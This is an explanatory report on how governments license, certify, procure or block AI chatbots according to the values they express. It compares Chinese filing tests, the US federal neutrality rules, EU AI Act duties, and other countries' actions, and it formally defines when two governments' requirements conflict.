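# Conflicting government approvals of one AI system's values

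## What it means for a government to approve an AI system's values

A government approves an AI system's values when it officially accepts, for some purpose, how the system handles questions on which people disagree. Such questions include who owns a disputed island, whether to help a user write a leaflet against a president, and how to describe a religion that some readers follow and others have left. Approval may take the form of a licence, an entry in a register, a certificate or a clause in a purchasing contract. So far, most approvals have concerned chatbots and the language models behind them. China has required companies to clear such services with a regulator since 2023, and in 2025 the United States made political neutrality, as the White House defines it, a condition of selling language models to federal agencies. Companies often offer one model in many countries, so two governments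 can approve or demand different behaviour from the same product.

The government rules at issue are *value requirements*, which cover what a model should output, refuse, favour or treat as true. AI companies must also follow rules on privacy, copyright and technical security, but a model can satisfy all of those and still give an answer that a ministry finds unacceptable.

### What a language model's values are

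A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, following patterns in the text its developer trained it on. The model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly the units of its neural network act on one another, store these patterns. The training process adjusts the weights automatically. A model needs other software to become a product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and software for processing content. An official may examine the model while the public uses the system.

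In this report, an AI model's "values" are stable tendencies in what it asserts, refuses and favours. The term does not imply that the model cares about anything. A model has a value in this sense if its answers lean the same way when many people ask about the same kind of issue in different words.

Whether models have values even in this thin sense depends on how stable a value has to be. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated about 300,000 requests in which two legitimate aims conflict. In one, a user wants to promise a company board a guaranteed saving, without any caveats. The researchers put the requests to twelve models and scored each answer from 0 (strongly against a given value) to 6 (strongly for it). The models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 requests, and their differences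 followed company lines. Anthropic's Claude models leaned towards ethical responsibility, Google's Gemini towards emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and xAI's Grok towards efficiency.

Earlier work had credited large models with coherent preferences because their choices between pairs of statements fitted a single scale. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) set a harder test in *Incoherent Values?*. They reasoned that a model which picks A over B should also pick an improved A over B. They wrote 100 sequences of seven statements, each statement more worth choosing than the last, and compared every statement with 30 fixed alternatives. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 were consistent with the order of the whole sequence in 41.3% of cases, and in 58.6% when it had time to reason. The measure is strict, since one small dip in preference anywhere in a sequence counts as a failure, but the result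 is hard to reconcile with the model having a settled outlook.

An approving government can tolerate much of this incoherence. It mainly wants to know how the model responds on a few subjects, where models can have very marked tendencies, and rarely needs to know whether the model's answers about animals fit its answers about taxation. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, asking each question in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese model BaiChuan refused about 60% of the time and DeepSeek about 36%, while OpenAI's GPT-4o never refused.

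An examiner who asks an AI system each question once, in one wording, learns rather little about its values, because the answers can change between runs and with the task. In the experiments of *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 gave inconsistent answers to over half the queries in a subjective task, choosing an emoji for a tweet, when each query was run five times. Their answers in mathematics were stable. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) describes models whose expressed priorities shift readily towards whatever objective the task sets, although some values shift less than others.

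### Where developers set them

Developers shape these tendencies at several points between the raw text and the user's screen.

Training data affects what a model treats as ordinary fact and the tone it uses by default. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) further trained an open model, Llama-2-13b, on media that the Chinese state scripts or curates. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers to Chinese-language questions about China's politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons. The researchers also found that such media made up 1.64% of the Chinese documents in a public training collection. A state that controls its press can therefore influence a model through its training data without contacting an AI company.

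After this first training, developers use fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to change which of many possible answers, including refusals, a model gives. Fine-tuning trains the model on chosen examples, while reinforcement learning rewards wanted outputs and penalises unwanted ones.

A *model specification*, the developer's written statement of how its models should behave, changes what further training aims for. Anthropic calls its own a constitution. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a "chain of command" that ranks instructions, with a small set of hard rules that neither users nor business customers can override and a larger set of defaults that they can. For example, a user who asks for insults in fun will usually get them despite a default against abuse, but no instruction should get the model to help with a bomb.

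A company can change how one product behaves, or how that product behaves in one country, without retraining the model. It does this through the system prompt, the standing instructions it places before each conversation. Filters are separate programs that check the user's request or the model's draft answer, and they change what gets through without changing the model.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a restriction in the serving software affects only the provider's own service, whereas one in the weights is present in every copy of the model. Outsiders often cannot tell which kind they are seeing. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten commercial models for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) and found patterns in their refusals of political requests, but it could not determine from the outputs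 whether training data, later training or a deliberate restriction had caused them. Asking the model does not resolve this either, because the Board found models that cited rules against criticising named leaders and then criticised other named leaders on request.

### Forms of approval

From here on, an *approval* means any official act that accepts a model's values for use. The Global Network Initiative's *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* (2025), from a forum of technology companies, civil society groups, investors and academics, sorts state action on AI into binding law, non-binding guidance, investment, procurement and informal influence. This section instead groups approvals by what officials look at and what they can do about a failure, and lists them roughly from the most legal force to the least.

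| Form | What officials mainly examine | Consequence of failing |
|---|---|---|
| Licence or filing before release | The service, and the developer's account of its data and safeguards | No lawful launch |
| Certificate of conformity | The system and its technical documents, against a published standard | No lawful sale for the uses that the standard covers |
| Prohibition enforced afterwards | Answers that have already reached users | A fine, an order to change the service, or a block |
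| Condition of a government purchase | Documents about the model and the vendor's process | Loss of the contract, while other sales continue |
| Contract for a national edition | The model as delivered, against agreed terms | Whatever remedy the contract provides |
| Informal pressure | Whatever an official happens to have noticed | Nothing in law, possibly a good deal in practice |

China's system is the main working example of filing before release. Providers whose services could sway public opinion must complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. By November 2025, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, 611 generative AI services and 306 apps had registered. The regulator also acts after release, and Pan and Xu describe a campaign between April and July 2025 in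 which it had companies strengthen their filters for politically sensitive content.

Certification is familiar from toys and medical devices, and the nearest equivalent for AI is the assessment of high-risk systems under Article 43 of the European Union's AI Act. That procedure concerns risky uses more than a chatbot's general outlook, which may not lend itself to certification. According to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), American administrative law would expect a certifying agency to have precise criteria backed by evidence, apply them consistently, and have a reasonable basis for failing a model. Consistency is the difficult part. When Zhang and colleagues gave three AI judges the full text of OpenAI's specification and asked whether particular answers complied with it, any two judges agreed only about 70% of the time. Human examiners might do better, but much of the disagreement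 came from the wording of the principles, which they would also have to interpret.

Purchase conditions avoid some of this trouble by relying on documents. Under an executive order from the White House (2025), developers who sell to the US government may not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs, unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them. Whether a developer has broken this rule depends partly on its intent, which test questions cannot reveal, so the order lets vendors meet its transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or evaluations. The Office of Management and Budget, which directs federal purchasing policy, turned the order into required contract terms in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary,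 *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, agencies must ask for at least an acceptable use policy, summary cards about the model, system or data, and resources for users. The guidance discourages agencies from demanding the model's weights (Federal News Network, *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools*, 2025).

An agency that accepts a document of this kind accepts a statement of what the developer intends, which may be inconsistent in places and which the developer's models may not fully follow. OpenAI concedes that its released models do not fully match its specification, because training lags behind revisions, sometimes teaches the wrong behaviour, and never covers every situation. Zhang and colleagues measured the gap for five OpenAI models. On randomly chosen conflict requests, their judges faulted or doubted the answers of all five in 1.1%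 of cases. The figure rose to 5.1% on requests where the five models disagreed most with one another, and many of those failures were traced to contradictions in the specification.

A government that contracts for a national edition of a model has a say in it before it is built. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists several state-backed models, including Singapore's Phoenix, whose developers trained it to understand the country's policies and legal documents. A government with an ordinary subscription to a foreign company's service has much less say.

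Informal pressure is the hardest form to study because it may leave no record. The Global Network Initiative uses the American term "jawboning" for cases where officials threaten regulation, or hint at withholding a benefit, to get a company to change its model. Governments have also made informal requests that few would object to, such as the British government's agreement with leading developers to test their models before launch. Outsiders cannot easily distinguish such requests from jawboning, and the Oversight Board has asked AI companies to tell users when government pressure, formal or informal, has shaped an answer.

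### Testing a finished model and dictating its answers

Suppose two governments license the same chatbot, and both care about a disputed island. In the first country, officials ask the finished model several hundred questions. When they ask about the island, it replies that two states claim it and explains why. The officials would have preferred a reply more sympathetic to their country, but they find this one tolerable and approve the model. In the second country, the ministry sends the developer a sentence stating that the island has always belonged to the nation, and grants the licence once the chatbot reproduces it.

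Both governments have issued licences that might look identical, but the first permitted values that somebody else chose, while the second imposed values and then checked that the developer complied. The second government's licence shows that the developer obeyed, but little about how the model would have answered without the government's requirements. The first government could also approve a dozen models that each describe the island differently, whereas all the models the second approves will give the same account.

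Current practice includes examples close to both. The Dutch evaluation project in *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026) scored more than 30 existing models on qualities such as bias, factuality and honesty so that public bodies could compare them. China's 2023 rules require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values".

Testing an AI system's values becomes harder to distinguish from dictating them once developers know what the examiners will ask. A company that expects a question about the island will train its system for it, so a test that formally dictates no answer has most of the effect of dictating one. Pan and Xu offer some evidence that official expectations have this effect. ChatGLM, the one Chinese model in their study that derived from a version released before the 2023 rules took effect, refused 10% of the political questions, compared with 32% to 60% for the other three. That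 is a single model, and Pan and Xu call their study observational.

A government can also impose values that it never wrote down, because developers may go further than the state asked. Liu and colleagues argue that a company which must turn a broad political rule into specific refusals risks punishment for allowing too much and has less to fear from blocking too much. Their tests are consistent with this. Chinese-developed models refused some plain criticism of the government that did not involve organising, although research on Chinese social media censorship has found that the state often leaves such criticism up.

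### Why permission to sell is not endorsement

*Ratification* is approval given in the name of a people, meant to make a model's values legitimate as well as lawful. Governments and companies have an interest in treating a licence as ratification, but a licence is poor evidence that a people has approved the model's values.

A government can permit a range of values without endorsing any of them. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT are sold side by side in many countries, though Zhang and colleagues found that they differ in whether they put ethical responsibility ahead of efficiency. If permission meant endorsement, the people of each country would have endorsed both priorities. The sensible reading is that their governments have found no reason to forbid either. Even that overstates it for a product that nobody examined before release, since the authorities may not have looked. A purchase condition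 covers even less, because it settles only what a government will use in its own offices.

In a democracy, the rule behind a licence comes from an elected legislature or from officials who answer to one, so an approval under that rule has some public authority. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) rests much of its case for building legal rules into AI systems on this point, since law ideally comes from transparent and accountable institutions. But this authority covers only the rule, which settles only a few of the questions on which a model's answers lean one way or another. The company's own specification and training settle most of the rest, and Kolt and colleagues observe that such specifications lack sufficient public input. The argument is weaker still where people cannot safely criticise the government, because the absence of protest against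 an approved model is almost no evidence of what they think of it.

Evidence that a population endorses a model's values would have to come from something like a referendum, a representative survey or a well-informed citizens' panel. OpenAI collects public comments on its specification and has changed the text in response, though its staff give the final approval. Any such endorsement would also need renewing, because the product changes under the same brand. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that, in tests on material from Wikipedia between July and September 2025, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the time and its successor, GPT-5, refused 1.2% of the time.

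## What China, the United States, the European Union and others require

China has the most extensive approval procedure of the governments that make demands about a model's values. Before launch, a developer there must show that its service handles politically sensitive questions acceptably, and official standards list the passing scores. The United States sets conditions only for models that federal agencies buy. The European Union bans certain uses and outputs and places extra duties on developers of the most capable models, but no EU official approves a chatbot's opinions. Several other governments have acted mainly after a chatbot caused offence.

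### China: published tests before launch

The legal basis is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023 and contain the duty to uphold core socialist values. The measures are written in general terms. For example, *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer by Bit Wise for the newsletter ChinaTalk, cites a clause that calls for "effective measures" to make output more accurate and reliable but gives engineers no criterion to test against.

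Technical standards set out the testable version of China's requirements. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published the first, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in February 2024. Companies were to assess themselves against it and submit the report when they filed. Its successor, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654, took effect on 1 November 2025. It is formally only a recommended standard, but its introduction links it to filing, testing and evaluation, and Bit Wise thought that the draft might become binding in practice. Some of the companies that have to meet the standard helped to write it, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek.

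The applicant is whoever offers the service to the public, through a chat window or a programming interface, even if another company built the model. The 2024 document added that a service built on someone else's model must use one already on file with the authorities. Some readers took this as a ban on foreign models such as Meta's Llama 3, while some Chinese lawyers thought a company could still get a licence if it fine-tuned the foreign model enough. The national standard omits the clause, but a service built on a foreign model still faces the same tests.

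Those tests depend on a list of 31 risks in five groups. Eight fall under violations of socialist core values:

- inciting people to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system
- endangering national security and interests, or harming the national image
- inciting separatism, or undermining national unity and social stability
- promoting terrorism or extremism
- promoting ethnic hatred
- promoting violence, obscenity or pornography
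- spreading false and harmful information
- anything else that laws and regulations prohibit

Nine more risks concern discrimination, five concern commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and seven concern other people's rights, including privacy and reputation. The last two, gross inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, apply to sensitive services such as medical information. The copyright and privacy risks are not value requirements in the sense used here, and many governments would accept much of the rest. The risk of harming the national image is more distinctive, because a true statement can harm a country's image.

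The company builds three banks of questions, updates them at least monthly, and tests its model on samples from each.

| Test | Smallest bank | Questions sampled | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of answers | 2,000 questions, covering all 31 risks | 1,000 for human checking and 1,000 for automated checking | At least 90% of answers free of every listed risk |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500, covering the core-values and discrimination risks | 300 | At least 95% refused |
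| Questions the model should answer | 500, covering China's political system, history, culture and other subjects | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The 90% mark applies to the model's original output, which the standard defines as output that nothing has processed further. On paper, then, a company cannot pass the content test by filtering out a model's bad answers before they reach the user. It has to change the model's training, or at least its standing instructions.

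The mark is also an average across subjects. A bank needs only 50 questions on each of the core-values and discrimination risks. In a bank of 2,000, a model that gave forbidden answers to all 50 questions on separatism but no others would score about 97.5% and pass. An official who cared mainly about separatism would learn little from the overall score.

The easiest way to pass the other two tests is to have the model refuse anything that sounds political, and the 5% ceiling on refusals prevents this. The model may refuse no more than 15 of the 300 questions sampled. The questions must cover China's system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health, with at least 20 on each. A chatbot that refused to discuss all of these subjects would fail, but one that refused only the history questions might still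 pass, because a bank of 500 needs just 20 of them, or 4% of the total.

However, the company chooses the questions, and 20 easy ones about the political system are enough to satisfy the rule. This may help explain how Chinese models could refuse 32% to 60% of Pan and Xu's political questions when the 2024 document already set a ceiling of 5%. Pan and Xu did not use an official question bank, so their results don't prove that anyone broke the rule. But they show that a model can be on the market while the ceiling applies and still refuse a large share of the political questions a user might ask.

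The 2024 document made both refusal rates requirements, but the 2025 standard moved them to an appendix marked "for reference", so the ceiling now has less formal weight. The main text keeps the 90% mark and a general rule that the model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to elicit illegal content, and must answer all others. However, the question banks must now cover every language the service supports, which makes it harder for a model to pass if it answers more freely in English than in Chinese.

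#### Training data and official checks

The standard applies to the training data as well as to the finished model. Before collecting from a source, such as a website, the company must check a sample and exclude the source if more than 5% of the content carries one of the listed risks. It must check again after collection. Under the reference method, human checkers examine at least 4,000 items of each type of data, and at least 96% must be clean. Automated tools examine at least 10% of the total, and 98% of that must be clean. A company that uses foreign data must combine it with domestic data in a reasonable proportion, which the standard does not define. These rules may affect a model's outlook as much as the tests of the finished model do, given how few documents Waight and colleagues needed to shift a model's answers about China's politics.

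Companies can run all these tests themselves or hire an outside agency, but people in the industry told Bit Wise that almost none hired one. Each company then submits its question banks, its list of blocked keywords and the rules it gives to the people who label training data. The keyword list should have at least 10,000 entries and change at least weekly.

Regulators get access to the model before launch and run their own tests, so a company that passes its own tests can still be refused a licence. The official tests decide the outcome and are not public. Provincial offices of the internet regulator often want scores above the minimum in the published standard. NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services, advises developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of 2,000 and to show a refusal rate of at least 97% instead of 95%.

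A service cannot lawfully launch unless it passes filing. The 2024 document let a company apply without meeting every provision if, for each one it missed, it explained what it had done and how it planned to comply, or proved that another measure worked equally well. After approval, the company must monitor what users enter, suspend those who repeatedly enter forbidden material, and repeat its assessment after an important update. Bit Wise notes that the draft did not make clear which updates count as important.

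A passing score may not reflect how the model behaves in ordinary use. The question banks test single questions and answers, and companies are not required to have anyone try to trick the model over several turns. An anonymous technology worker in Beijing said that companies could use non-compliant training data and conceal it. The American translators of the 2025 standard doubted that officials could enforce its stricter parts in an industry that releases new models so quickly.

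In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai scored AI models on their compliance with Chinese safety expectations. ByteDance's model scored 66.4% and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 7.1%, according to the Financial Times. Both companies have since replaced those models, and the Fudan test was not the official one, so the 66.4% score does not mean ByteDance's model would have missed the official 90% pass mark. But the gap suggests that an American developer at the time could not have obtained Chinese approval for the model it sold at home.

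### The United States: conditions on what agencies buy

US Executive Order 14319 of 23 July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", sets out two "Unbiased AI Principles" for federal purchases. OMB memorandum M-26-04 of 11 December 2025 applies them to contracts.

The first principle, *truth-seeking*, requires language models to be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". They must "prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is "incomplete or contradictory".

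The second is *ideological neutrality*. Models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into the outputs unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". A model may therefore write a partisan speech for a speechwriter who asks for one.

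The two principles are harder to apply together than separately. An answer about the causes of a civil war should be historically accurate, but people who disagree about those causes often accuse one another of ideology. A model may look partisan if it reports one account as established, or evasive about the facts if it reports several. The memorandum contains no sample questions, list of approved answers or method for deciding such cases. Its main advice on applying the principles is that their relevance varies with the use. For a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, for example, truthfulness is likely to matter more than neutrality.

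The rules affect companies only if they want federal business. The rules apply to executive departments, military departments, independent agencies and wholly owned government corporations, and to every language model they procure, whatever its intended use. New solicitations have had to include the terms since the date of the memorandum. Agencies should also amend existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before they use an option to extend one. National security systems are exempt, although OMB encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. The rules do not cover a contractor's own incidental use of AI for administrative work. They also do not automatically cover a model that an agency obtains under a free open-source licence, because there may be no vendor to sign a contract. The agency should still check such a model against the principles before using it.

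Officials examine documents. Besides the usage policy, summary cards and user resources described earlier, every vendor must provide a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. An agency that wants more assurance, for instance because the public will use the chatbot, can ask for much more:

- the system prompt, and in particular how it tells the model to respond when information is incomplete or open to interpretation
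- the kinds of output that filters block
- the results and methods of the vendor's own bias tests, such as paired questions on political topics
- any training or development that took place outside the United States, and in which country
- any change made to comply with the regulation of another government

Only the last item deals directly with conflicting approvals. A company that has altered a model to pass China's tests or meet a European duty may have to disclose the alteration to an American agency, which can then consider whether the altered model still meets the principles. Such a change is not in itself a violation under the memorandum. If the company made the change only in a separate foreign version, it can presumably say so.

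Agencies often get AI models through resellers or inside other software, and a reseller may know little about how the developer trained the model. OMB accepts that how much an agency can learn will depend on how willing the developer is to cooperate through the intermediary. Agencies can ask vendors that are not the developer to disclose the controls they have added, such as extra filters or further fine-tuning.

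The agency decides, without a pass mark, whether it has enough information to conclude that the model complies, so two agencies could reach different conclusions about the same product. One biased answer is not enough for a vendor to lose a contract. However, agencies must make the relevant requirements material to eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate the contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct an identified problem.

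The memorandum expressly does not cover regulation of non-government AI use, and the Federal Trade Commission's consumer-protection powers rest on separate law. The conditions could still affect the public product if a developer chooses to maintain one model for everybody. The memorandum will expire on 11 December 2027 unless the director of OMB decides otherwise.

### The European Union: duties about harm and rights

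The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems by the risk of their uses. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes four categories: unacceptable risk, high risk, transparency risk, and minimal or no risk. A chatbot's opinion of a president or a disputed island does not by itself put it in any of the higher categories. But the Act often refers to fundamental rights and EU values, and some of its duties affect what a model may produce.

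In July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026) amended the EU AI Act, delaying the rules for high-risk systems and adding two prohibitions. The dates below follow that regulation and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Duty | Bearing on a model's values | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
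| Original prohibited practices | Some: bans manipulative and exploitative systems | 2 February 2025 |
| Documentation, copyright policy and training summary for general-purpose models | None | 2 August 2025 |
| Risk duties for the most capable general-purpose models | Some: includes risks to fundamental rights | 2 August 2025 |
| Labelling and other transparency duties | None | 2 August 2026, with some existing systems given until 2 December |
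| Ban on non-consensual intimate material and child sexual abuse material | Direct: names outputs that a system must not produce | 2 December 2026 |
| Requirements for high-risk systems | Some: bias and fundamental rights in listed uses | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

#### What is already banned

Article 5 of the Act prohibits a short list of practices. The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, describes them in *Prohibited practices* as manipulative, exploitative, or used for social control or surveillance, and as violations of fundamental rights and Union values. The ban on manipulation could apply to a chatbot that pushes users towards harmful decisions, but authorities must assess each case on its facts. The ban does not prescribe which side of a political question a model should favour.

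The two prohibitions that began to apply on 2 December 2026 are more specific about output. One covers systems that generate or alter realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without their explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* traces them to a Commission review of May 2026, which found a possible gap in the law on both subjects but judged it too early to assess how the original prohibitions were working.

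Supplying an ordinary image generator, one not built to produce such material, is illegal if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get the material out of it without significant technical changes, and if the supplier lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The regulation's preamble mentions safeguards such as training the model to refuse, screening requests and classifying outputs. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The legislators acknowledged that the bans restrict freedom of expression, and they confined the rule on intimate material to realistic depictions of identifiable people, which excludes cartoons.

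The Chinese standard also lists obscenity among its risks, but officials there can compare a model's test results with a set percentage. A European supplier has no such figure and has to persuade the regulator that its safeguards were good enough for the particular system. Safeguards that were good enough in 2026 may no longer be enough in 2028.

#### What makers of large models must do

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of *general-purpose models*, which can perform many different tasks and underlie most chatbots. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists three duties that apply to all these developers: technical documentation, a copyright policy and a published summary of the training content. A developer can meet all three whatever its model's political outlook.

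Developers of the most capable of these models have further duties under the EU AI Act because the models may pose a *systemic risk*. The legal definition covers actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread at scale. Under *Article 55*, developers must test their models, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure.

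The mention of fundamental rights could create a requirement about a model's values. If a model that millions of people use for advice consistently gave worse answers to members of one religion, its developer might have to treat this as a systemic risk and correct it. But the developer makes the first assessment and chooses the remedy, and officials do not give it a list of questions about religion with a required score. It can show compliance by following an approved code of practice or by proposing another adequate method for the Commission to assess.

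#### What conformity assessment will cover

In the EU, high-risk systems will undergo a procedure closer to China's. The *EU AI Act* (2024), as reproduced in AGORA, a public database of AI laws, defines *conformity assessment* as demonstrating that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements for such systems. These requirements include standards for training data that are meant to catch discriminatory bias. Some organisations that use the systems must also assess their effect on fundamental rights.

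None of these requirements apply yet. Those for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The Commission had planned earlier dates, but the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

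Outside assessors will review only some AI systems. The 2026 regulation lets assessment bodies seek designation only for AI in regulated products and for biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces or infer their emotions. A general chatbot that answers questions about history is in neither category. Its developer may now process sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, to look for certain kinds of bias in a system that is not high-risk, but the provision explicitly creates no obligation to do so.

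#### Who enforces the Act

Since the July amendments, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, has had exclusive responsibility for systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, including the best-known chatbots. There are exceptions for areas such as regulated products and law enforcement. The Office also has exclusive responsibility for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. A national authority that suspects an infringement can ask the Office to investigate, and the Office must say within four months whether it will.

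This arrangement makes it less likely that two EU countries will reach opposite verdicts on the same chatbot under the AI Act, but it does not stop them from applying their own criminal or media laws to what the chatbot produces.

The Office can inspect premises, demand access to a system, accept binding commitments and impose fines. It can also restrict a system or order it off the market. If a company doesn't comply with an order, the Office can add penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover for each day it fails to comply. These powers apply mostly after a product is released, so an ordinary chatbot can go on sale in the EU before anyone has approved its answers.

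### India and Vietnam: broad principles and uncertain procedures

India briefly asked online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering under-tested or unreliable AI models to Indian users. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology gave this instruction in an advisory on 1 March 2024, which also told platforms to make sure that their AI did not permit bias or discrimination or threaten the integrity of elections. The previous month, a government minister had accused Google of breaking Indian law after its Gemini chatbot, asked whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, gave an answer that cited critics of his policies.

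The ministry did not explain in the advisory how to apply for permission, what it would test or what score it would accept. After start-ups and investors objected, it replaced the advisory on 15 March. The new version dropped the permission requirement and instead required platforms to label unreliable models, but it kept the requirements on bias and elections. Companies therefore have to judge for themselves what counts as bias, knowing that an answer about the prime minister prompted the original advisory.

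Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, which the National Assembly passed in December 2025 and which took effect on 1 March 2026, includes respect for ethical standards and Vietnamese cultural values among its basic principles. It also prohibits using AI to create or spread fake content that could seriously endanger national security or public order. High-risk systems must undergo a conformity assessment before use, much as in the EU. The reference to cultural values is broader than anything in the European text, and how much it requires of a chatbot will depend on how officials interpret it.

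### Blocking a chatbot

A government without a licensing system can still withhold approval by having internet providers block a service. The clearest cases involve Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X.

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia followed a day later, after people used it to make sexual images of real women and of children. Indonesia's communications minister called non-consensual sexual deepfakes a serious violation of human rights and dignity. Malaysia's regulator said it had already sent notices to X and xAI, and that the companies' replies relied too heavily on users reporting abuse. Both countries restored access within about a month, after the companies offered further safeguards.

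Neither government had tested Grok before its launch or published a score for it to reach. But the conditions they later negotiated with one company for lifting the blocks served the same purpose as a required score. The EU also banned the harm at issue by statute later that year, so a single set of safeguards might have satisfied all three authorities.

In July 2025 a court in Ankara, Turkey, ordered a block on some of Grok's content after the chatbot insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, the country's founder Mustafa Kemal Atatürk and religious values. Insulting the president is a crime in Turkey. The order was narrower than those in Southeast Asia because it blocked particular answers and left the service running. This was possible because Grok posts replies publicly on X, where each has its own address. Most chatbots write a new answer for each user privately, so a court that objects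 to one answer would have to block the whole service unless the company changed the model.

### The regimes compared

The table shows the position in early December 2026, except for the blocks, which are past events.

| Regime | Who must comply | What officials examine | Pass mark | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, filing before launch | Providers of public services that can shape opinion or mobilise people | The company's own test results and question banks, then the model itself | Published minimum of 90% acceptable answers; reference rates of at least 95% and at most 5% for refusals; officials often expect more | No lawful launch |
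| United States, M-26-04 | Vendors selling language models to federal agencies | Documents, and user reports of bad outputs | None; each agency judges | No contract, or termination if the vendor refuses to correct a problem |
| EU, prohibited practices | Suppliers and professional users of AI systems | The system's purpose, effects and safeguards | Safeguards that are reasonable and adequate, for the two newest bans | Fines, corrective orders or withdrawal |
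| EU, systemic-risk duties | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | The developer's risk assessment, tests and incident reports | None in numbers; a code of practice or another adequate method | Fines or corrective measures |
| EU, high-risk systems | Providers of systems for listed uses or in regulated products | Technical documents and quality management | Conformity with the Act's requirements | No lawful sale for those uses, once the rules apply |
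| India, 2024 advisory | Online platforms that offer AI models | Nothing before launch, since the ministry withdrew the permission rule | None published | Possible legal action under existing internet law |
| Vietnam, 2025 law | Developers, suppliers and users of AI | Conformity of high-risk systems; other conduct after the event | Broad principles, including Vietnamese cultural values | Penalties under Vietnamese law |
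| Indonesia and Malaysia, blocks of January 2026 | xAI and X | Images that had already circulated | Safeguards negotiated with the government | Loss of access to the country's users until restored |

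## When two approvals cannot both be met

A company that offers one chatbot in Shanghai, Berlin and Washington answers to three governments with different demands, but these need not conflict. China's rule against obscenity and the EU's ban on intimate images of people who have not consented both restrict the sexual images a generator can produce. When two governments want opposite answers, the company can often give each country its own. A conflict remains only if two governments claim authority over the same conversation and no response satisfies both.

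### A definition of conflict

Let x be a request, the exact words a user sends to a model, and let Aᵢ(x) be the set of responses to x that state i permits. A state with no rule about x permits every response. Refusals and warnings count as responses, so a state that forbids all discussion of a subject still permits at least one response.

No government has authority over every conversation. The *reach* of a requirement is the set of users, places and uses to which a government claims it applies. Each time someone sends x, the exchange may fall within the reach of requirements from one government, several, or none.

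Suppose first that the company runs one uniform model, which treats the same words the same way wherever they come from. The company can comply everywhere only if, for every x, the sets Aᵢ(x) of all the states it serves have at least one response in common. For two states, this means A₁(x) ∩ A₂(x), the set of responses that both permit, must not be empty. With more states, overlap between each pair is not enough. Imagine three possible descriptions of a disputed island, a, b and c. One state permits a and b, another b and c, and the third a and c. Each pair of states permits one description in common, but no description satisfies all three.

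A *regional variant* is a version of a model or service whose behaviour the company changes for one country or region. Variants can respond differently to the same words, so the company needs less agreement between states. For each exchange, it needs only one response that every state with reach over that exchange permits. If only one state has reach, any response it permits will do.

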